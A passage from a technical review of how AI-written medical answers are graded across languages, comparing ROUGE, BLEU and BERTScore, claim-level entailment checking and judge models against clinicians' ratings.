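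For Arabic and Hebrew summaries, ROUGE-L had a correlation of −0.18 with raters' completeness scores. This rose to 0.12 with a tokenizer that splits words into smaller pieces. BLEU's correlation rose from −0.10 to 0.40 when the researchers first reduced every word to its dictionary form. Pooling the two languages may also explain some of the negative correlations. Raters gave the Hebrew summaries much higher marks, so if Hebrew also had lower overlap for technical reasons, the pooled correlation would be negative even if the score worked within each language. Still, both fixes take little effort and are worth trying when evaluating answers in such languages.

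BERTScore works on text without spaces between words, but its reliability depends on how much text in the language its embedding model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues used separate models for English and Chinese, and for all other languages a multilingual model trained on 104 languages. They found the multilingual model less stable in languages with little digital text. An English model will produce plausible-looking scores for Swahili text, so evaluators need to check which model the software has loaded.

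A model trained only on the target language is often better. In the news study, switching from the multilingual model to single-language models raised the correlation with completeness from 0.07 to 0.21 for Japanese and Turkish, but lowered it from 0.16 to −0.03 for Spanish and Ukrainian.

### MORQA: medical answers in English and Chinese

*MORQA* provides the most direct evidence on medical answers in languages other than English. Yim and colleagues collected 16,041 expert judgements of answers to questions from four sources. Two sources contain patients' questions with photographs, one about skin conditions and the other about wounds, and both are in English and Chinese. The third contains English questions that the public sent to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the fourth contains Chinese online consultations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the candidate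 answers for every source except the NIH questions, for which the team reused answers and ratings from a 2017 competition.

Two practising dermatologists rated the English skin answers, and a surgeon and an emergency physician rated the English wound answers. One graduate of a Chinese medical school, who had done no residency and was not practising, rated all the Chinese answers. The Chinese correlations therefore measure how closely each score matches one person's judgment of whether an answer is consistent with the references, and a second Chinese doctor might have judged differently.

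The table gives the average of three kinds of correlation with the human ratings. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the last column shows the results for GPT-4o as a judge.

| Test set | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, skin | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| English, wounds | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| English, public's questions | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
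| Chinese, skin | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Chinese, wounds | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Chinese, consultations | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

On the Chinese wound answers, ROUGE-L scores did not correlate with the ratings, while GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.39. On the Chinese skin answers, ROUGE-2 correlated with the ratings as well as GPT-4o did. Each test set has about 300 answers, which makes the correlations uncertain by roughly ±0.1, so the difference on wounds is clear but the small differences on skin are within the margin of error.

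Yim and colleagues think the simpler scores did well on some Chinese sets because the answers were short. One reference answer in the skin set is just "Consider: plantar wart", and the Chinese name for the wart, 跖疣, is two characters long. When the diagnosis makes up most of the answer, an answer that shares those two characters is probably right. This may also be why ROUGE-2 beat ROUGE-L, which counts matching single characters even when they are scattered through a long answer. Wound advice takes several sentences, and two doctors will seldom word it the same way.

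The correlations for surface scores are low in most of these sets, and Belmadani and colleagues found similarly low correlations in French: 0.25 for ROUGE-L, 0.17 for BLEU and 0.15 for BERTScore. GPT-4o's correlations are not high either. But much stronger models have since superseded GPT-4o and the other judges in *MORQA*, while ROUGE and BLEU are fixed formulas, so *MORQA*'s results are weak evidence of how a current judge would compare with them.

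The team also scored the physicians' own wound answers as if a model had written them. They compared one physician's answer with the other two physicians' answers, and compared GPT-4o's answers with all three. In Chinese, the physicians' answers got a ROUGE-L of 0.23 and GPT-4o's got 0.50, but the human scores were higher for the physicians, at 0.975 against 0.66 for GPT-4o. Having three references instead of two gave GPT-4o a better chance of a match, but that is unlikely to explain a score twice as high. When GPT-4o was the judge, it also wrongly favored its own answers, giving them 0.78 and the physicians' 0.66. In English, the ROUGE-L scores were almost equal, at 0.44 and 0.45.

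### When overlap favours the wrong gene

ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer slightly above a right one, which averages over hundreds of answers don't show. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested four small open models and one small commercial model, GPT-4.1-nano, on 100 English questions, each asked ten times. One question was about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a disease in which benign bone tumours grow. GPT-4.1-nano gave the two genes in the reference answer, EXT1 and EXT2, while MedGemma 1.5 4B, a Google model trained on medical text, gave a different gene, GNAS. The wrong answer had a ROUGE-L of 0.16 and the right one 0.15.

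A difference of 0.01 is negligible, so ROUGE-L could not distinguish the two. The quality score could, with 0.00 for the wrong gene and 0.92 for the right ones. BERTScore was no more useful than ROUGE-L for comparing the models, because all five had averages between 0.84 and 0.85, while their average quality scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

That quality score comes from another language model, gpt-oss:20b, and no clinician checked it. This hardly matters for the gene question, because anyone can compare the gene names with the reference. The score is harder to judge for another question, which asked whether the sedative alprazolam can lower blood pressure. The reference described one study of emergency patients in whom it did, and an answer that said yes got 0.83. GPT-4.1-nano answered that alprazolam is not normally used to treat high blood pressure, which is true, and got 0.04. This arguably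 answers a different question, but a physician might well have graded it less harshly.

### What surface scores are still good for

Surface scores are still useful for checking the wording itself. A long answer that matches the reference almost word for word is probably a copy, which may mean that the model saw the test set during training or that the prompt accidentally included the reference. Buskila found no exact match in 5,000 answers and took this as a sign that the models had not overfitted to the reference answers, but this is weak evidence because a model can memorise content and still rephrase it. Searching for long runs of shared words would be a more sensitive test than exact match.

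A score near zero can mean that a model has answered in the wrong language. Papineni notes that a text sharing no words with the reference gets a BLEU of 0, however fluent it is, and an English answer to a Thai question will share little beyond numerals and drug names. Answer A also has a BLEU of 0, so evaluators should read any answer that scores zero. A language-identification program detects the wrong language more directly.

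Overlap also shows how much a model's wording varies between runs. In Buskila's test, between 76% and 99% of a model's answers to the same question were worded differently, yet their average BERTScore against one another was 0.94 to 0.97. Buskila concludes that the answers mostly meant the same thing. That is plausible, but the dangerous changes in the radiology reports also averaged 0.97. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two studies compared different kinds of text, but a high BERTScore can't rule out that one run in ten gave a different dose.

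When a score is very high but below 1, only a few words differ, and a program can list them. For answer B, the list would contain only *intramusculaire* and *intraveineuse*. An evaluator could send every near-copy with a changed number, route or negation to a physician, and so catch the errors that get the highest scores.

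## Comparing an answer with the reference claim by claim

In claim checking, the grader splits the AI's answer and the reference answer into claims, then compares the claims instead of the wording. This means the grader judges the route of injection separately. Scores based on surface wording miss a wrong route because it changes only one word out of many.

### The procedure

1. Split the reference answer into claims.
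2. Mark each claim as necessary or optional for this question.
3. Split the candidate answer in the same way.
4. For each pair of claims, decide whether the candidate's claim entails the reference's, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Check the leftover candidate claims, on which the reference is silent, against outside evidence.

Clinicians need to do steps 1 and 2 only once per question, before any model has answered, and both take much less time than writing the references. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) used English questions from patients of an online clinic. Doctors spent about 400 hours writing 201 reference answers, about 30 hours splitting them into 1,589 claims, and 20 hours marking each claim as a "must have" or a "nice to have". GPT-4 drafted the splits, and the doctors corrected or added to about 7% of its claims. Just over half of the final claims were must-haves.

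In step 4, one text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Inject into the thigh muscle" entails "inject into a muscle", but the reverse doesn't hold. The grader, usually a language model, also needs a rule for what counts as a contradiction. The instructions in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of patient summaries, count an opposite finding, a different value, a different drug and a different degree of certainty as contradictions. They also forbid the model to use its own medical knowledge at this step, so it must label a claim "not addressed" if the reference omits it, even if the claim is plausible.

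The rule on certainty makes sense for a patient summary, where a possible diagnosis is not a confirmed one. It may be too strict for treatment advice, since "consider a second dose" would count as contradicting "give a second dose". Clinicians should decide such cases when they mark the reference.

Comparing every pair of claims is feasible for short answers, but a long answer can contain dozens of claims. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, matched claims from Wikipedia biographies, some of which contained hundreds. They used embeddings to find up to five similar claims for each claim, and a language model then classified only those pairs. Embeddings alone could not have distinguished contradiction from agreement, because contradictory pairs had an average similarity of 0.885, within the range for pairs that agreed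 (0.843 to 0.960).

Manes and colleagues tested each reference claim against the whole candidate answer rather than against each of its claims. This takes fewer comparisons, and it works when two sentences of the answer together convey one reference claim. The evaluator still has to split the answer into claims to find those that match nothing in the reference, a step Manes and colleagues didn't take.

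### Coverage, contradictions and unsupported claims

The comparison gives three measures:

coverage = necessary claims that the candidate entails / all necessary claims

contradiction count = number of reference claims that the candidate contradicts

unsupported-claim rate = leftover candidate claims that outside evidence does not support / all candidate claims

Manes and colleagues use the first two, which they call "comprehensiveness" and "hallucination rate". The second name is too broad, because the measure counts only errors on points that the reference mentions. Answer D would have a hallucination rate of zero despite its invented age limit.

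The reference answer on anaphylaxis has four necessary claims: the drug, the dose, the route and the repeat dose.

| Answer | Coverage | Contradictions | Leftover claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0 | Thigh (true) | 0 of 5 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1 (route) | None | 0 of 4 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0 | None | 0 of 3 |
| D | 4 of 4 | 0 | Age limit (false) | 1 of 5 |

Answer A, which had the lowest word-overlap scores, is now the only one with full coverage and no errors.

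B and C have the same coverage, 75%, although B's error is far more dangerous than C's omission. Combining coverage with precision (the share of the candidate's claims that are correct) into an F1 score doesn't solve this. B scores 0.75, C 0.86 and D 0.89, so D, which would deny adrenaline to older patients, scores higher than C, which is only incomplete. An answer that said just "Adrenaline 0.5 mg" would score 0.67, below B, though it contains nothing false. An evaluator should therefore report the three measures separately. If a single verdict is necessary, one option is to pass only answers with full coverage, no contradictions and no invented claims.

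The results also depend on how finely the clinicians split the reference. B gets credit for the dose because 0.5 mg matches, but that dose is correct only for injection into a muscle. If the reference claim were "the intramuscular dose is 0.5 mg", B would cover two claims out of four. Manes and colleagues had a similar problem with a doctor's answer on blood-pressure treatment for people with diabetes, which recommended either of two drug classes but not both. They kept both options in one claim, because two separate claims would have required an answer to recommend both.

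A long answer can also make an error look minor. D's invented age limit is one claim in five, or 20%, but in an answer with 19 true claims it would be only 5%, so the number of invented claims is worth reporting alongside the rate.

### Why entailment in both directions is too strict

Some researchers treat two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to score entailment in both directions and kept the lower score. Answer A would fail such a test. It entails the reference, but the reference doesn't entail A because only A mentions the thigh. Any other correct detail missing from the reference would also make an answer fail.

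Pandit and colleagues used the test for a different purpose, to make sure that each false answer they generated to a medical question differed in meaning from the correct answer. A low score does show a difference, but that difference can be either a true addition or an error.

If the grader requires only that the candidate answer entail the reference, A passes. D also passes, because it contains everything in the reference, so the grader must still check any claims that the reference doesn't contain.

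A finer set of labels helps separate these cases. Song and colleagues distinguish pairs of claims that match exactly, pairs in which one or both claims add detail, contradictions and unrelated pairs. On 600 test pairs, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, had an average accuracy of 93.2% across the labels, almost the same as GPT-5.1. But the claims were in English and came from biographies, and GPT-5.1 had written many of the pairs by altering one claim in a specified way. Medical claims from real answers may be harder to classify.

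### From biographies to medical answers

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this method with *FActScore*. They asked language models to write biographies, split these into "atomic facts" and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would have lost information.

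Min and colleagues listed the assumptions behind the score, and most of them do not hold in medicine. The score gives every fact the same weight, though a wrong route of administration matters far more than an omitted injection site. It also assumes that the source does not contradict itself, but national guidelines differ. Missing content is ignored, so a model can raise its score by writing less. *K-QA* addressed weight and missing content by counting how many of the doctors' necessary claims an answer conveyed. The best model setup conveyed 67.7% of them.

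Splitting answers into claims was another problem. The method in *FActScore* worked on sentences such as "he was a pilot", but medical advice contains many conditions, instructions and expressions of sympathy. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) applied the *FActScore* instructions to English answers for patients. One sentence said that if some tests were rare, a doctor might recommend a specialist. The splitter turned this into the claims "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which dropped the condition and stated as fact that the tests were rare.

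Two annotators checked the claims from three answers. Only 14 of the 75 claims produced with the *FActScore* instructions were valid (18.7%), compared with 28 of 39 (71.8%) with instructions that Huang and colleagues wrote for medical text. VeriScore, another tool for splitting answers into claims, produced 9 valid claims out of 10, but it left out most of the content and found no claims in 44 of 300 answers. Three answers are a very small sample, but the differences are large. A tool that produces few invalid claims may be skipping the difficult sentences, so evaluators should also check what it leaves out.

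### How well claim checkers agree with clinicians

In *K-QA*, three physicians judged whether candidate answers entailed or contradicted 402 reference claims. Pairs of physicians agreed on 83.2% of the claims on average, with a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority verdict on 83.0%.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system, built on the open model Llama 3.1 70B, that checks statements about a hospital patient against the patient's records. The system labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. Twenty-five clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three labelling each one, and the majority label was the standard. Additional physicians reviewed 478 disputed statements.

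On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 88.8% of single claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% and 84.7%, respectively. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a majority verdict removes individual slips and so is easier to agree with than a single colleague. A fairer test would compare each clinician with the majority of the others.

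Most of the agreement also comes from supported claims, which are easy to judge. Among claims in these summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement among the three fell to 34%. Selecting such claims is bound to lower the figure, but 34% is roughly what results when one clinician objects and the other two don't, which suggests that clinicians seldom shared one another's objections.

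VeriFact's main weakness is that it often labeled claims "not supported" when the clinicians had labeled them "not addressed", especially in summaries written by doctors, who knew things that were not in the records. Merging the two labels raised agreement on those summaries by 10 to 15%. A grader with the same tendency would count A's remark about the thigh as an error because the reference doesn't mention it. Merging the labels would not help there, because the next step in grading depends on whether the reference contradicts a claim or doesn't mention it.

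Agreement also varies from one judge model to another. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared two biotechnology students with two judge models, all using the same marking scheme on 100 model outputs about biomedical claims. One judge model rarely gave the same verdict as either student. This shows that a good result for one judge model can't be assumed to hold for another, but not how often judges fail, because the sample deliberately included difficult cases and the students were not clinicians.

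### Deciding whether an extra claim is invented

A claim's absence from the reference answer proves nothing, and absence from a larger source doesn't prove much either. Huang and colleagues had a language model expand doctors' replies to patients with explanations and sympathy, without changing the medical advice. They then checked the same claims against different sources:

| Checked against | Claims judged true |
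|---|---|
| The doctor's original reply | 93% |
| GPT-4o's own knowledge | 70% |
| Medical articles and textbooks | 63% |

Judged by the literature alone, 37% of the claims would appear to be invented, although the model had added little of its own. The main reason for wrong rejections was that the search had found no relevant passage. A grader should therefore separate three outcomes. A claim is true extra information if a suitable source supports it, and invented if a source contradicts it. If no source addresses the claim, it stays unresolved, and the grader should search further or ask a physician before calling it invented.

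The age limit in answer D is easy to check because the French emergency guideline explicitly rules out any absolute contraindication, including in older patients. British guidance supports the thigh as the injection site. Whether other claims are correct depends on the country. For example, American guidelines recommend a statin for the 46-year-old woman with diabetes, but British guidelines don't. The checker therefore needs a current guideline or drug label that is valid where the patient is being treated. The checker also needs one to judge apparent contradictions, such as a second dose of adrenaline "after ten minutes", which French guidance allows.

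The checker should also quote the passage it relies on. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes this approach for models that cite sources in their own answers to clinical questions. A program first confirms that each quotation appears word for word in the source, and a judge model then decides whether the quotation fully supports the claim. The program can catch made-up quotations in any language, and a physician can review the rest without searching the guideline.

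Some sentences, such as the sympathetic "Your pain must be tiring", need no evidence, and an evaluator should not count them as claims. Otherwise, a kind answer could have a higher rate of unsupported claims than a curt one, or a lower rate if the checker accepts such sentences as true.

### How well models detect false medical statements

Researchers usually test detectors on errors planted in correct text. *MedHallu* has 10,000 English questions based on medical research papers, each with a correct answer and a false one written by a language model. GPT-4o detected the false answers with an F1 of 0.737 when it had only the question and answer, and 0.877 when it also had the source text. On the hardest items, providing the text raised its F1 from 0.625 to 0.811. All three screening models had failed to detect the false answers in those items, so low scores were likely. The improvement still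 supports giving the checker a source, although this test supplied the right passage instead of requiring a search for it.

Pandit and colleagues also let the models answer "not sure". With that option, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a verdict on only 34% of the items. The option could still be useful if physicians have time to read the rest.

*MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger English dataset and uses it to compare claim checkers, which split a statement into claims, with models that judge the statement directly. Performance is measured by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for true statements and the F1 for false ones. The claim checkers *FActScore* and *MedScore* got 0.49 and 0.54, while Llama-3-70B, judging directly, got 0.87. This doesn't show that splitting is a mistake, because both checkers used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to split the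 statements, and some statements came without the source text the checkers need. A Llama model of the same size had also helped to generate and filter the data, which may have favoured Llama-3-70B.

Results on three more English datasets with human annotation suggest that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Llama-3-70B scored 0.98 on clinical notes in which medical students had inserted errors, but only 0.51 and 0.63 on errors that language models had made themselves when summarising medical records and consultations. Other differences between the datasets may contribute to this gap, but a detector's score on planted errors probably overstates how well it would do on real answers.

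*Halluverse-M3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on general, non-medical text in English, Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Each model saw a correct text and a version with one planted error, and had to name the type of error. All 14 did best in English and worst in Hindi. On answers to questions, GPT-4o was right 88.6% of the time in English, 85.1% in Arabic, 84.6% in Turkish and 81.2% in Hindi. The table shows its accuracy by type of error.

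| Planted error | English | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 96.1% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| Wrong relation or detail | 86.7% | 82.9% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Added false statement | 74.4% | 71.5% | 70.3% | 67.4% |

D's age limit belongs in the last row, where accuracy was lowest in every language. Accuracy differed by about 22 points between the first and last rows, roughly three times the difference between English and Hindi, so the type of error affected accuracy more than the language did.

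GPT-4o planted the errors itself, which probably made them easier for it to detect. The Arabic, Turkish and Hindi texts were machine translations checked by native speakers, and the human annotators agreed less often in Hindi (a kappa of 0.74) than in English (0.83), so some of the gap between languages may come from the data. The much stronger models now available may have narrowed that gap. The task was also easier than real detection, because the models were given the correct text and told that there was an error.

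### Where the method fails in other languages

Even in English, the quality of claim splitting varies with the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check by two researchers of 410 claims from answers on people, science and geography. One claim misstated the original, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which grades veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07. Huang and colleagues got far worse results with the *FActScore* instructions, finding that only 18.7% of claims were valid. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a splitter that works on encyclopaedic text will work on advice to patients in Thai.

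Song and colleagues adapted five claim splitters, all designed mainly for English, to read French, Chinese and Azerbaijani and write their claims in English. The best was based on Claimify, which makes each sentence unambiguous before splitting it. Writing all claims in English makes them easy to compare, but it combines translation and splitting in one step, so a reviewer who sees only the English claim can't tell whether an error came from the model or the translation. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a multilingual competition on detecting false statements, avoids this problem with instructions to write each claim in its original language and put an English translation beside it.

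Pronouns are another reason to split an answer into claims before translating it. Suppose a French answer mentions *l'adrénaline* and *un antihistaminique*, then continues with *elle*. The pronoun is feminine, so it must refer to adrenaline. In English it becomes "it", which could refer to either drug, so splitting the translation would require guessing which one is meant.

Japanese often omits the subject or object. An answer might end with 5分後に再投与する ("give again after 5 minutes") without naming the drug. If the previous sentence mentions two drugs, the splitter may attach the repeat dose to the wrong one, and the grader will then wrongly record an omission and an invented claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, which puts such inferred words in brackets, as in "give [adrenaline] again after 5 minutes". A reviewer can then check the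 bracketed words first.

Errors of negation can reverse a claim. A correct French answer might include *L'adrénaline n'est pas contre-indiquée après 65 ans* ("Adrenaline is not contraindicated after the age of 65"). If the splitter drops the negation, the resulting claim is the false rule in answer D, and the answering model is wrongly marked down. A splitter can also add a negation, for example by turning "inject into the muscle" into "do not inject into a vein". *TUM-MiKaNi* therefore instructs the model not to introduce negation that the original lacks. A program could also compare each claim with its source sentence and flag the claim if only one of the two contains a negation, though it would need a list of negative words and prefixes for each language.

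The last step can fail if the checker consults only English sources. *Multi-FAct* (2024) translated the models' answers into English, split the translations into claims and checked them against English Wikipedia. This lets an evaluator use the same tools for every language, but a claim that is true only locally may look unsupported. Using sources in several languages introduces errors in matching facts across languages. *Disparities in Multilingual LLM-Based Healthcare Q&A* (Schlicht, Sayin and colleagues, 2025) matched health facts between English and four other languages with an F1 of 0.64 to 0.84.

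Schlicht and colleagues also found that models' health answers were closer to English Wikipedia pages than to those in the language of the question. A checker that relies on English sources will tend to approve such answers. If a model gives a patient in Turkey advice that follows an American guideline, a checker using the same guideline will mark the claim as supported even where Turkish practice differs.

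## Asking a judge model whether two answers mean the same

Claim checking takes several steps, and each can introduce errors. A judge model can instead compare the two full answers and classify them as clinically equivalent or not, which takes one request per answer. This also keeps every sentence in context, so no information is lost by splitting the answers into claims.

But a single verdict doesn't identify the error. A judge would give the same "not equivalent" to answer B, which recommends injecting half a milligram of adrenaline into a vein, and to answer C, which only leaves out the second dose. If the judge must also give a reason, a physician reviewing doubtful verdicts can see which difference it cited. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a test of clinical models in Brazilian Portuguese, required the judge to justify each verdict on a diagnosis in one or two sentences.

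### What counts as equivalent

Belmadani and colleagues told their judges to treat two answers as equivalent if "the essential expected information is covered". Extra or missing details didn't matter as long as the candidate answer was still an acceptable response to the question. Under this definition, answer A passes and B fails. C passes only if the judge decides that the second dose isn't essential. D could pass, because its false age limit counts as an extra detail.

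*MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test based on long medical conversations, has a stricter rule. Its judge gives no credit to an answer that is false, unsupported or "incomplete enough to be wrong". This rule would exclude D, but a judge could also fail A for mentioning the thigh, since nothing in the reference supports that detail. An evaluator could instead mark the necessary parts of the reference and tell the judge to reject any false medical statement but ignore true additions.

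### Whether the judge may use its own medical knowledge

Evaluators disagree about whether a judge may use its own medical knowledge in addition to the reference. For the open questions in *MediQAl*, Bazoge told the judge to go by the expert's answer alone and "never rely on your own medical knowledge or external resources". But the prompt also required the judge to consider how differences between the answers would affect patient safety, which is hardly possible without medical knowledge.

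In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) removed the options from multiple-choice questions to make them open-ended. They expected the judge to use its medical knowledge because the official answer might not be the only correct one.

Each choice has its own risks when the reference is flawed or applies only locally:

| Reference answer | Judge must follow the reference | Judge may use its own knowledge |
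|---|---|---|
| Wrong or out of date | Passes answers that repeat the error and fails correct ones | Can pass a correct answer, if the judge knows better |
| Incomplete | Can't tell D's false age limit from A's true remark about the thigh | Can tell them apart, but may still overlook the error |
| Correct in one country only | Grades by the local guideline | May fail a correct British answer on statins because American guidelines differ |

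Flawed reference answers are common enough to matter. The physicians in the Polish study discarded 167 of 1,200 items because the questions were poor or outdated. A senior physician then reviewed 74 disputed verdicts and still found three official answers that conflicted with current medical knowledge.

A judge told not to use outside knowledge may still use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judge models on general, non-medical questions. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and counted a verdict as right only if it followed the new reference. The table shows the accuracy of two of the judges on science questions.

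| Judge | Wrong reference | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Random | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | Plausible | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | Plausible | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Across the judges, accuracy fell most on candidates that matched the new reference, because the judges often rejected them despite the match. A stronger instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on the random references from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points.

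The plausible references more closely resemble an outdated guideline, and GPT-5 handled them well, so this problem may be small with a recent judge. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly than for long-established ones. If the same is true in medicine, the riskiest references are local ones that conflict with a well-known rule. An evaluator can test for this by altering a few references and checking whether the verdicts change.

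Allowing the judge to use its knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will, either. The 74 disputed verdicts were cases in which one expert disagreed with seven judge models, all of which had given the same verdict. The seven included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After setting aside the three with faulty official answers, Lasik and colleagues sorted the rest by the likely cause of the disagreement:

| Feature of the answer | Answers | Accepted by the expert, rejected by all judges | Rejected by the expert, accepted by all judges |
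|---|---|---|---|
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Valid reading of the question that the exam did not intend | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detail than the official answer | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Non-existent medical term | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Misspelled medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

The first row describes answers like D, which contain the expected information but add something false. All seven judges accepted all 14. The second row shows the opposite mistake, in which the judges rejected a valid answer because it differed from the official one. This row is less certain, because 13 of its 20 cases came from one expert who had done poorly on the control questions.

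Some of the non-existent terms mix Polish with English or Latin. A judge model can usually infer what such a term means, but a Polish doctor would take it as a sign that the answer is unreliable. The physician reviewed only disagreements, so the table shows which mistakes judges tend to share but not how often they make them.

A reasonable compromise is to have the judge follow the reference on the points it covers, and to use claim checking for anything the answer adds. The judge could also return a third verdict, "the reference may be wrong", which would send the item to a physician.

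### Scales and the language of the instructions

Belmadani and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict, while Bazoge used a scale from 1 to 10. *Beyond English benchmarks* used both kinds of grading. It marked each diagnosis correct or incorrect and gave each treatment plan separate scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. This makes sense because a treatment plan is more often partly right than a diagnosis is.

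A score from a judge model may not mean the same thing as an equal score from a physician. For *HealMed*, experts and a judge model both scored 45 answers in each of three languages, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows their average scores for how well the answers matched the reference.

| Language | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.64 | 3.62 |
| Chinese | 4.24 | 3.62 |
| Japanese | 4.76 | 3.71 |

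The judge's averages barely differ between languages, so the disagreement in Chinese and Japanese comes mostly from the experts' higher scores. The Japanese experts may have been more generous, or the Japanese answers may have been better in ways the judge's scores didn't reflect. In either case, a pass mark that suits the Thai scores would be too strict for the Japanese ones.

A judge may also score the same answer differently the next time. Buskila found only moderate test–retest reliability on questions about medication, with an intraclass correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical scores. A yes-or-no verdict avoids small fluctuations, but the verdict on a borderline answer can still change. With a scale, the evaluator can choose the pass mark that best matches a physician's verdicts, which a yes-or-no question doesn't allow.

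Averages on a scale can also hide technical failures. Bazoge gave 0 to any output without a readable final answer. Some reasoning models turned the open question into multiple choice and answered with only a letter, so their low scores partly reflect formatting. Counting such outputs separately is better.

Belmadani and colleagues, Bazoge and *Beyond English benchmarks* all used English instructions for the judge, although the answers were in French or Portuguese. Belmadani and colleagues reasoned that their judges were trained mostly on English text and might follow French instructions less reliably. That is plausible, but they didn't test French instructions. An evaluator who already has answers labelled by physicians can run the judge with instructions in each language and keep the version that agrees better with the physicians' labels.

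### Five judges and one physician

Belmadani and colleagues also ran the most detailed test of such verdicts in French. They took 100 questions with reference answers from *MediQAl* and had five small models (4 to 13 billion parameters) answer each question. A physician specialising in neurovascular medicine read all 500 answers and accepted 150 (30%).

A second physician labelled ten of the answers and agreed with the first on nine. With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the judges' results measure agreement with the first physician.

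The physician who graded the answers could be lenient. One question asked how to perform indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the larynx, and the reference answer named a laryngeal mirror with a headlamp or a flexible nasal endoscope. The physician accepted four of the five answers, including one that described a long procedure involving an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears. A judge model that rejected this answer would count as wrong in the results, though many physicians might also reject it.

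The best surface score, ROUGE-L, correlated at only 0.25 with the physician's verdicts. Length probably contributed, since references in *MediQAl* average 35 words and three of the five models wrote answers of more than 1,600 characters. Even their correct answers therefore had little overlap with the references. The judges' verdicts correlated at 0.27 to 0.45 with the physician's, so the weakest judge was hardly better than ROUGE-L.

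Bazoge had already found that a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, separated models far more than surface scores did. The judge gave 82 out of 100 to OpenAI's o3 and 24 to a small fine-tuned model, BioMistral-7B-SFT, but their BERTScores were 77 and 74. The judge's gap is more believable because the two models had 73% and 28% accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the same collection.

Belmadani and colleagues report each judge's precision and recall. The counts and kappas in this table are derived from those percentages.

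| Judge | Answers accepted | Correctly accepted (of 150) | Wrongly accepted (of 350) | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63 (12.6%) | 48 | 15 | 76.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 (20.2%) | 66 | 35 | 76.2% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 130 (26.0%) | 84 | 46 | 77.6% | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 207 (41.4%) | 108 | 99 | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 409 (81.8%) | 147 | 262 | 47.0% | 0.15 |
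| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.0% | 0 |

All five judges had the same instructions, yet Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, accepted more than six times as many answers as GPT-5.1. Much of this difference doesn't show up in accuracy. GPT-5.1 was 76.6% accurate, but a program that rejected every answer would be 70% accurate. GPT-5.1 rejected 102 of the 150 answers that the physician accepted. Qwen3-Next-80B had the highest kappa, 0.45, which is still far from perfect agreement with the physician.

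An evaluator might still prefer GPT-5.1 because it wrongly accepted only 15 answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, argues that wrong acceptances inflate a model's score, while wrong rejections only make the evaluation more conservative. This is sensible if the aim is to keep bad answers out, but it is a poor basis for estimating how good a model is. If a stronger model got 90 of 100 answers right and GPT-5.1 kept the same error rates, GPT-5.1 would accept only about 29 of the 100. It might reject fewer if the answers were clearer, but a study of small answering models can't show whether it would.

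### How verdicts depend on the answering model

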